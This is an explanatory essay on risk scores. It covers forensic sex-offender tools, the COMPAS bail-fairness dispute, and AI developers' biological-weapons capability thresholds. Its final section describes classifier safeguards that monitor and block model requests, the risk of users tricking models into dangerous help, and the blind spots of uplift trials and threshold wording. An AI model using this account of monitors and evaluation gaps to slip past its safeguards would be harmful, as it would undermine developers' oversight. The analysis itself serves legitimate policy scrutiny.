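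All these evaluators worked for the state. In a contested trial, each side may bring its own expert, and the side that hires the expert may affect the score. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They trained forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to use the Static-99R and the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), on which an assessor rates 20 traits, such as callousness, from 0 to 2. Later, 108 of them came back for what they thought was paid consulting work. The researchers randomly assigned each one to the prosecution or the defence. Each briefly met a lawyer who claimed to represent that side, and then scored files on the same four offenders.

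Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. At that difference, if scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give the same man a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. The differences were generally larger on the PCL-R than on the Static-99R, which leaves less room for opinion.

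The random assignment makes this good evidence, since in real cases a lawyer may choose an expert who already tends to give high or low scores. But the experts never met the offenders. They also didn't have to defend their scores under cross-examination, and might have been more careful if they had. The effect could instead be larger in practice, because these experts spent only minutes with the lawyer and no future work depended on pleasing him. The effect was also an average, so it doesn't show that every expert is biased, and a court can't tell from a score alone whether the expert who gave it was biased.

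### England's dangerousness test

England planned to use a broader test to decide which dangerous people to detain and treat. In 1999 the government proposed special measures for people with "dangerous and severe personality disorder", a category that officials had created and psychiatrists did not use as a diagnosis. It opened units in high-security prisons and hospitals, mostly for men it could already hold under a sentence or mental health law. To be admitted, a man had to be more likely than not to commit an offence causing serious harm from which the victim would struggle to recover. He also had to have a severe personality disorder linked to that risk.

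A man's disorder counted as severe if he scored 30 or more out of 40 on the PCL-R. It also counted if he scored 25 to 29 and had a personality disorder other than the antisocial kind, or if he had two or more diagnosed personality disorders, whatever his score. The standard error of measurement on the PCL-R is about 3 points, which means that many men scoring near 30 could fall on the other side of the cut-off if assessed on another day or by another assessor.

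A risk score like the Static-99 almost never meets the standard of "more likely than not". On the 2008 rates, only a score of 10 gives a chance of reoffending above 50% over five years, and one of Virginia's 3,140 prisoners scored 10. In a systematic review, *Detention of People with Dangerous Severe Personality Disorders* (2001), Buchanan and Leese also concluded that the state would have to detain several people to prevent one from acting violently. It would need to detain fewer than two if everyone it detained was more likely than not to be violent. The comparison is rough, because the English programme covered violence as well as sex offences and used several instruments.

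### Would professional judgement do better?

The best defence of actuarial scores is that clinical judgement is usually less accurate. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared the two across 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and clinicians did substantially better in only a small minority of studies. For sexual violence, JLARC reports that clinicians who rely on an interview and their own judgement have done no better than chance. Experienced clinicians who work through a list of known risk factors can match the actuarial tests.

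A formula gives the same result for the same facts. Its developers chose the weights by checking what happened to thousands of people, whereas an evaluator rarely learns what became of the men he assessed. Allegiance is also less likely to affect the answer when the question is whether a man has four earlier sentencing dates. So if Virginia had dropped the Static-99 because of its faults and relied on its evaluators, it would have needed about four times as many full evaluations and would probably have made more mistakes.

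The American psychologist Paul Meehl, who began the modern debate, described when judgement should override a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The prisoner who feared he would abuse more children is a similar exception, as is a man with a high score who is too ill to attack anyone. But such exceptions are rare. An official told JLARC that perhaps three to five dangerous men a year scored too low for review. If evaluators can override the score whenever they like, they will probably find too many exceptions. In *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (2009), Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found that in the few studies where clinicians had adjusted actuarial scores, the adjustments made predictions worse.

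JLARC recommended taking the test and the score out of the statute and letting professionals treat the cut-off as a guideline. The legislature took years to do so. The score of 5 was still in the statute in 2015 (Justia, *2015 Code of Virginia*, 2015), and a 2018 bill replaced it with a requirement for an "evidence-based assessment protocol" (LegiScan, *VA SB267*, 2018). The law now names no test or score. Two agency heads must approve the protocol, and one of them reports on it to the legislature every year. According to Nelson Smith (2025), who then ran the state's behavioural health department, the current protocol dates from July 2018 and combines the Static-99R with other risk factors that research supports.

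From 2021 to 2023, the state screened 1,361 prisoners and referred 117 of them (9%), compared with 24% under the old rule. Courts found 82 of the 117 to be predators, which is 70% of those referred, up from 40%, but only 6% of those screened, down from between 9% and 10%. Smith's successor, Daryl Washington (2026), takes the higher success rate in court as a sign that the protocol identifies high-risk offenders effectively. This is fairly weak evidence, because a narrower screen will usually raise that rate and the courts have tended to follow the evaluators. A better check would be to count how many of the men screened out later committed another sex offence. The state could do this because those men are free, but it can't test its predictions about the men it detains in the same way.

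## Risk scores in bail decisions

Virginia applied its cut-off to convicted men, but American judges also use risk scores to decide who should wait for trial in jail, when defendants are still legally innocent. After an arrest, a judge often has only a few minutes to decide whether to release someone and on what conditions. A common condition is *money bail*, a sum the defendant must post to get out. The judge is supposed to set the mildest conditions that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe.

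Even a short mistaken detention can do lasting harm. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, notes that pretrial detention affects a defendant's chance of conviction, and that people awaiting trial make up two-thirds of American jail inmates.

The scores that judges see don't all predict the same thing. More than 40 counties use the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine risk factors to estimate the chance of *pretrial misconduct*, meaning that the defendant misses a court date or that police arrest him for a new crime. A text message might prevent a missed court date, but a judge who sees only a combined score can't tell which kind of misconduct to expect.

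COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, gives separate scores for reoffending, violence and failure to appear. Its reoffending score is meant to predict a new offence within two years, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. A bail judge needs to know the risk before trial, which may be a much shorter period. COMPAS is also harder to contest than a simple points system. It uses 137 questions, and ProPublica pointed out that defendants can't find out what produced their scores because Northpointe treats the calculations as proprietary.

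### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges used them mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. It matched the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 with their later criminal records, and counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

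| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged (false-positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders not flagged (false-negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because its error rates differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants not to have been flagged.

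Northpointe based its defence on the last row, claiming that flagged defendants were equally likely to reoffend whatever their group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this property *predictive parity*. Other researchers who defended COMPAS checked its calibration, the property that the Static-99 lost when its published reoffending rates turned out to be too high. They found that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova's analysis of the Broward data confirmed both claims, at least approximately.

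Some critics also objected that a score of 5 is only "medium" risk. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, the false-positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The higher cut-off mistakenly flagged fewer people but increased the ratio between the two groups' rates.

Differences in criminal record explain part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. COMPAS also uses education and employment, which may explain some of the rest.

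By a third standard, COMPAS was equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but not very accurate for either. Given two defendants of the same race, it ranked their risk correctly about 62% of the time in both groups. Its violence score, which matters most for public safety, did worse. Only about 20% of the people it flagged were arrested for a violent crime within two years.

### Why the error rates differ

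Chouldechova showed that predictive parity and equal error rates are usually incompatible. The proof only requires counting the people who receive a flag. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false-positive rate, FNR its false-negative rate and PPV its positive predictive value. As shares of the whole group, the flagged people are:

Flagged and reoffend = p × (1 − FNR)

Flagged and do not reoffend = (1 − p) × FPR

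PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so the second quantity divided by the first must equal (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a risk score has the same positive predictive value and the same false-negative rate for two groups, their false-positive rates can differ only because their odds of reoffending differ. The group with the higher base rate of reoffending must then have the higher false-positive rate.

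Suppose a court uses a risk-scoring tool on 1,000 people from each of two groups. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A (base rate 50%) | Group B (base rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 160 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 27% |

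The court could equalise the false-positive rates in several ways, but all have drawbacks. It could ignore a random third of the flags in Group A. The predictive value would stay at 60%, but 100 more reoffenders would go unflagged. Or it could flag another 80 people in Group B who won't reoffend. This would help nobody, and it would raise that group's false-positive rate to 40% and lower its predictive value to 50%.

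A more sensible option is to give the groups different cut-offs and accept somewhat different predictive values. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best approach in some cases, and finds that allowing even small differences in predictive value gives much more room to adjust the error rates. But two people with the same score would then be treated differently because of their race, which would be very hard to justify in an American court.

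The identity shows that some gap was unavoidable in Broward County, but it doesn't determine how large. If the predictive values and false-negative rates had been the same for both groups, the difference in base rates would have made the Black false-positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the cut-off also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders (72%, against 52% of white reoffenders). A single cut-off usually catches a larger share of the reoffenders in a group with higher scores.

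Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that doesn't depend on a cut-off. They treat each score as a probability and set three conditions:

- within each group, a score of, say, 30% means that 30% of the people who receive it reoffend;
- people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups;
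- people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. The first condition makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y). In Group A that means x = 1 − y, and in Group B it means x = ⅔ × (1 − y). Both equations can be true only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means the tool gives every reoffender a score of 100% and everyone else a score of zero.

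Kleinberg and his co-authors also show that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is close to one of those exceptions. The result also applies to scores that people assign, so a court can't avoid the conflict by replacing the software with judges' own estimates of risk.

### Which kind of fairness matters?

Kleinberg and colleagues decline to say which condition to give up, and the choice can't be made on mathematical grounds. One good argument for calibration is that a judge who wants to detain everyone above a certain level of risk needs a score to mean the same thing for everybody. COMPAS scores were not calibrated between women and men. Of the women rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended, compared with 61.2% of the men, so a judge who treated the rating the same way for both would have been too hard on women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County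 didn't use it.

Calibration isn't enough, though. A tool could give every member of Group A a score of 50% and every member of Group B a score of 40%. It would be perfectly calibrated if those were the groups' actual rates, but a court using a cut-off of 45% would detain all of Group A and none of Group B.

Equal error rates would rule that out. They also respond to the natural complaint that a person who won't reoffend has done nothing to deserve a higher chance of jail than a similar person in another group. But a group's false-positive rate depends on who else police arrest. If police arrested another 500 members of Group A for trivial offences, and all were obviously low risk and never reoffended, the group's false-positive rate would fall from 40% to 20% without helping the 200 people who were wrongly flagged.

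Neither measure includes the cost of an error. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. By the cost-ratio rule, a ratio of 15 would justify detaining anyone with more than about a 6% chance of reoffending. In ProPublica's data, 31% of defendants with low-risk COMPAS scores reoffended, so the rule would jail the average low-risk defendant. That is hard to accept when "reoffending" includes minor offences, which suggests that the same ratio should not be used for every kind of arrest.

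The harm a mistaken flag does also depends on what the flag leads to. Some agencies use risk scores to choose who gets help, and a mistake then does little harm, as with Binet's special lessons.

### What arrest records leave out

All these calculations treat an arrest as an offence. Chouldechova cites Federal Bureau of Investigation figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people counted as not offending may not have been caught. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, some or all of the difference in base rates will come from policing rather than offending.

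The base rates of 50% and 40% in the worked example could come from two groups that reoffend equally often. Suppose 60% of each group commit a new offence, and police arrest five in six of the offenders in Group A but two in three in Group B. A tool that predicted arrests accurately would then overstate the danger from Group A relative to Group B. Checking its calibration against arrest records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the records contain the same distortion.

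*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data set included too many reoffenders, and that the overall reoffending rate should have been 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The correction hardly changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it lowers the predictive value. With the same error rates and the corrected base rate, about 52% of flagged defendants would have reoffended, not 61%.

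No record shows whether a jailed defendant would have turned up to every hearing, just as none shows whether a healthy driver who lost a licence would have driven safely. A researcher therefore can't compare a judge with an algorithm simply by looking up outcomes, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, get round this by comparing judges who are assigned cases more or less at random. Suppose one judge releases 70% of the defendants below a certain risk score, and 10% of those released misbehave. Another releases 90%, and 14% misbehave. The two judges see similar defendants, so the stricter one must be detaining some of the riskier people whom the other releases. Extending the line suggests that about 16% would misbehave if the court followed the algorithm and released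 everyone below that score. This is an extrapolation, but the main results held up when the researchers tried several ways of doing it.

### How judges use the scores

Kentucky provides some of the best evidence on what happens when judges receive a risk score, because the state changed the rules while keeping the score the same. Judges could already see whether a defendant was rated at low, moderate or high risk of pretrial misconduct. From June 2011, a new policy required them to consider that rating and recommended against money bail for anyone rated at low or moderate risk, though judges could still overrule the recommendation.

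Megan Stevenson studied the policy in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also increased a little. After accounting for regional trends, she found no effect on racial disparities in detention. The results matched neither reformers' hopes for many more releases with no loss of safety nor critics' expectation that the tool would widen racial gaps.

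Albright later separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. She compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, who received a lenient recommendation under the policy, with those just above it, who did not. She then subtracted the difference between the two groups from before the policy. Some judges may have ignored the ratings until the policy required them to look, so she also accounted for that. The recommendation alone increased decisions without money bail by 30% to 40% in these borderline cases.

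Albright suggests that a recommendation matters to judges who already know the risk because it reduces their liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. She didn't observe judges' motives directly, but her results fit this explanation better than the idea that judges learned something new. Decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points even for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, and judges didn't need a tool to see that these people were low risk.

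Judges can also cite risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports this practice from interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, who were under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Interviews can't show how often this happens. But if judges cite a score only when it supports what they already wanted to do, the score gives their decisions more authority even though it didn't inform them.

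The strongest recent study of how judges override risk-score recommendations is by Angelova and colleagues. It covers a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw both a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Judges often departed from the recommendation, jailing people with low scores and releasing people with high ones.

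The study compares each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so a judge's strictness doesn't skew the comparison. Overrides made the results worse for 90% of judges. In the 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues estimate that overrides raised pretrial misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 extra cases per 1,000 people released. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. Adjustments to actuarial scores for sex offenders had also made predictions worse, but the bail study is much stronger evidence because it uses real decisions and accounts for the defendants whom judges detained.

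The result was similar across groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. It also held when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new violent crime. This makes it less likely that the judges were pursuing some other reasonable goal, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates. However, the study covers one city, and judges might add more in a court with a worse algorithm.

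The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court would have trouble identifying them in advance, because they were no stricter or more lenient than their colleagues, had similar years of experience, and overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. The one clear difference in background was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

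The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been charged with a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants in other cases.

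## Biological-weapons thresholds for AI models

A court can check its risk score by releasing defendants and counting how many miss a hearing. An AI developer has no equivalent check for biological weapons, because it needs to know whether a model could help someone start an epidemic before anyone tries, and it can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. It has to test a less dangerous task and infer from the result whether the model could help with a real attack.

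Developers nevertheless set *capability thresholds*, which describe the levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. These safeguards restrict the model in ways its users notice, and almost none of those users have any interest in weapons.

### What the thresholds describe

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Their current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a threshold called "High". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* defines it, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out its consequences.

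| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help lets them do | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and use them | ASL-3 safeguards or stronger |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Develop and use new types of weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | Safeguards at least as strong, on a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
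| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | No release until safeguards have reduced the risk enough |

ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards with two parts. One part is meant to stop users from getting dangerous help, mainly through *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers and block some of them. The other is meant to stop thieves from copying the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

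CB-2 is the more specific of Anthropic's two thresholds. A model crosses it if it can replace specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred worldwide, for a team building a weapon capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19. The team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the industry respond with safeguards that even well-funded attackers probably couldn't defeat, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard on its own.

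The definitions of CB-1 and High depend on the words "significantly" and "meaningful", without giving a number for either. Both companies also fix the date of the comparison. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is sensible because ordinary tools keep improving. If each of three successive models made an attacker 1.5 times as effective as the one before, no single release would look alarming, but together they would make the attacker 3.4 times as effective.

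### From a quiz to an attacker

The cheapest tests consist of biology questions. Some cover facts, and others require the model to work out why a laboratory procedure has failed. Models have improved so quickly that developers can no longer learn much from most of the published multiple-choice sets. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI systems were approaching perfect scores on most of these sets and clearly beating human experts, although most systems had been below expert level in early 2023.

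A high score on such a test is much less informative than a low one. Suppose 99% of dangerous models would pass a quiz, but so would 60% of harmless ones. If a developer thought beforehand that its model had a 20% chance of being dangerous, a fail would cut that to under 1%, while a pass would raise it only to 29%. Tests of this kind therefore work only while models fail them. Anthropic calls them "rule-out" evaluations in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (a *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model).

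*Expert red-teaming* tests more directly whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Specialists in biological defence spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model, then report how much it gave and what it got wrong. The result is a judgement that depends on which specialists the developer hires.

An *uplift trial* measures how much better people do a harmful task, or a stand-in for one, with the model than without it. It is a much better test than a quiz, because a model might know a great deal and still help a beginner no more than a search engine would. It is also expensive. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial.

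Participants in most such trials produce a written plan. To carry out even a good plan, an attacker would still need materials, persistence and *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that laboratory workers learn by doing and find hard to write down. The evidence is therefore weakest at what Kane calls extrapolation, here the step from trial results to the real world. Anthropic acknowledged in the 2025 card that it didn't know how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

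### Claude Opus 4 and the first activation

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. These were the model's main results for the threshold that later became CB-1.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial, written plans | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
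| Virology questions with images | Average score of experts, 22.1% | Above it, but so was the previous model |
| Questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Laboratory-skills questions | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three |
| Expert red-teaming | None | More risk in some areas, but still critical errors |

These results support different conclusions, and Anthropic had no formula for combining them, just as the courts had none for Joseph Smith's five IQ scores. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks. Those scores fell in the middle zone, where the rules called for further evaluation, and Anthropic left the model under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

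The uplift trial came nearest to measuring how much a model would help an attacker. Anthropic recruited participants through two outside firms, in groups of eight to ten, and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a rubric.

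The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Dividing by the control group's score gives an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4 (Anthropic presumably used unrounded scores).

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was below the lower cut-off of 2.8×, in the range that Anthropic's own analysis called acceptable. Anthropic decided that it was too close to the cut-off to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and the statistics support that decision. Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If this is the standard deviation among participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the uplift runs from about 1.8× to 3.6×, and there is nearly a 30% chance that the true figure is above 2.8×. If the margin means something else, the range is probably wider. The uplift would have reached the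 cut-off, with no change in the Opus 4 group's scores, if one person in a control group of nine had scored 23 points lower.

No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5× uplift, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect score of 100% would have been an uplift of only 4×. Anthropic's alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means a gap of 80 percentage points. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave the question open, but by this measure it could not show that a model was dangerous. That was tolerable in 2025, when Anthropic mainly wanted to rule out the ability, but it would be a serious fault in a test meant to establish that a model had crossed the threshold.

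Evidence also suggests that the score overstates the danger. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. A plan can earn points on a rubric for the parts that are right, but a real attacker would need all the essential parts to work.

Anthropic didn't need to settle any of this, because its policy required ASL-3 safeguards if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it. When Anthropic announced the safeguards for Opus 4, it said it didn't know whether the model needed them. This *precautionary activation* puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer safeguards, whereas Alabama puts it on the prisoner who wants protection from execution.

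The rule for weighing errors makes precaution easy to defend here. Even if a model has only a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold, safeguards are justified if leaving a dangerous model unguarded is more than 19 times as bad as guarding a harmless one. An epidemic is surely worse than that. But the same argument would justify safeguards on almost any model if the imagined epidemic were bad enough, so a developer also has to say how much risk it will accept.

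Having the safeguards ready helped. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing them when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them. On 14 May 2025 it also made the ASL-3 security standard slightly easier to meet by amending its policy so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous users were more likely to get help by tricking the model than by stealing it. This seems plausible, but a change to a standard just before its first use deserves some suspicion.

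OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It did so also as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice to the extent the threshold describes. In June its head of safety systems had said that he expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach High, as Fortune (2025) reported.

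Two leading developers had reached the same position within a few months, but this is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because both were reporting that they couldn't rule something out. Their assessments also weren't independent, since the major developers share at least one of the virology tests through an industry body.

### Trials in a real laboratory

A more direct test than assessing written plans is to have people do harmless laboratory tasks that need skills similar to those used in weapons work. Anthropic tried this in 2024 with eight participants and saw no sign that Claude helped. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people think, but the evidence is weak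 because the trial was so small and the tasks were fairly basic.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a much larger randomised trial, with 153 participants. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% (probably four of 77) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% (probably five of 76) of those who couldn't.

Almost nobody finished the sequence, so the main result rests on nine people. The two groups differed by one person, which does not show that AI is useless. The 95% range for the ratio of their completion rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. If AI had really multiplied the completion rate by 2.53, the figure for Opus 4 in the planning trial, a study of this size would have had about an even chance of missing the effect.

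Individual tasks provide more data. In an analysis chosen after the data were in, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. That leans towards a modest benefit but is compatible with no benefit. Such *post-hoc* analyses are also easier to steer towards an interesting result, even unintentionally.

A modest benefit per task could still matter. If a project needed three tasks in a row and the gains multiplied, a 1.4× gain on each would become 2.7× overall. Multiplying the ends of the range in the same way gives roughly 0.4× to 18×, so the trial is weak evidence about a long project.

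Hong and colleagues' results weaken the inference that a model that beats virologists on written questions will turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker, which the models of mid-2025, at least, did not do. The results are a good reason to distrust the question sets, and sceptics of the whole concern are right to cite them.

But the trial doesn't show how later models would perform. Its participants used models that were several months old when the results appeared, and newer ones may explain procedures better or detect more of a beginner's mistakes. People may also have become better at using them. The trial has even less bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-funded, trained teams rather than beginners.

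### The "zone of ambiguity"

When Anthropic (2026), which had supported the trial, rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results didn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The studies that might settle the matter took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

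Besides ordinary measurement error, developers face the problem that they replace their models quickly. A second IQ test can narrow the range of uncertainty for a prisoner, whose ability hardly changes from year to year, but a developer that spends a year narrowing the range for one model will already have replaced it.

Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic added safeguards because it could not rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, but this uncertainty was a weak argument for asking competitors to do the same.

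The rewritten policy relies less on thresholds as automatic triggers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, with outside review in some circumstances. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, for example when it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

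Anthropic gives two separate reasons for these changes. The first is that nobody can say exactly when a model crosses a threshold, which is true and supports publishing a fuller argument instead of a pass or a fail. The second is that if one developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. That may also be true, but it is unrelated to measurement and would apply even if everyone could measure the threshold perfectly.

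The practical consequences for CB-1 were small because Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards. Its assessments also became firmer over the spring. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged in April 2026 that this model had probably crossed CB-1. Most of the uncertainty is now about CB-2.

### Mythos 5 and the second threshold

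In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for general use. In the system card for both, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the CB-1 threshold and judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It called the CB-2 conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

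These statements are consistent, but only because CB-2 is worded as a test of whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist. A model could save a trained team months of work, and the team could still need that specialist for one crucial decision.

Anthropic had adopted this wording on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the release. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier description focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic presented the change as a clarification. Anthropic (2026) says that the new version better tracks the threat it is concerned about. This may well be right, since "assisting" a team could include trivial help. But significant uplift to a well-resourced team sounds much more like assistance than substitution, so the finding on Mythos 5 would have been harder to reconcile with the old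 wording. This doesn't show that the model would have crossed the old threshold, which may have had other conditions, or that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid that result. A rule against changing a definition between testing a model and releasing it would remove that suspicion with little downside.

Later assessments have been similar. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It thought Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain. It then judged that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold either.

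The decision on Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, probably fewer than ten. Relying on experts is reasonable because automated tests can't easily show whether a model has good strategic judgement. But experts can disagree even about familiar tasks, and nobody has many examples of new biological weapons against which to check their judgements of what is feasible.

### Warning levels below the threshold

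The wording of CB-2 makes it harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold than to conclude that it hasn't. Showing that it has requires evidence about a whole project, from design to use, which no ethical test can fully cover. But a developer can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to a single step at which the model still fails. An honest developer can therefore keep concluding that the model hasn't crossed the threshold while it gets better at every other step.

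Anthropic did put strong biology safeguards on the public version of Mythos 5. But it chose them at its own discretion, and an outsider can't tell what finding would have led it to choose more or fewer.

One proposal is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels before them. Each level would cover a step that currently stops most people and would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how much faster a team completes a harmless but comparable task with the model, or how often a human has to correct the model's work. The developer would announce in advance which safeguards each level triggers. After a partial result, it would have to add safeguards or explain why it wasn't doing so, rather than wait for complete evidence that will never be available.

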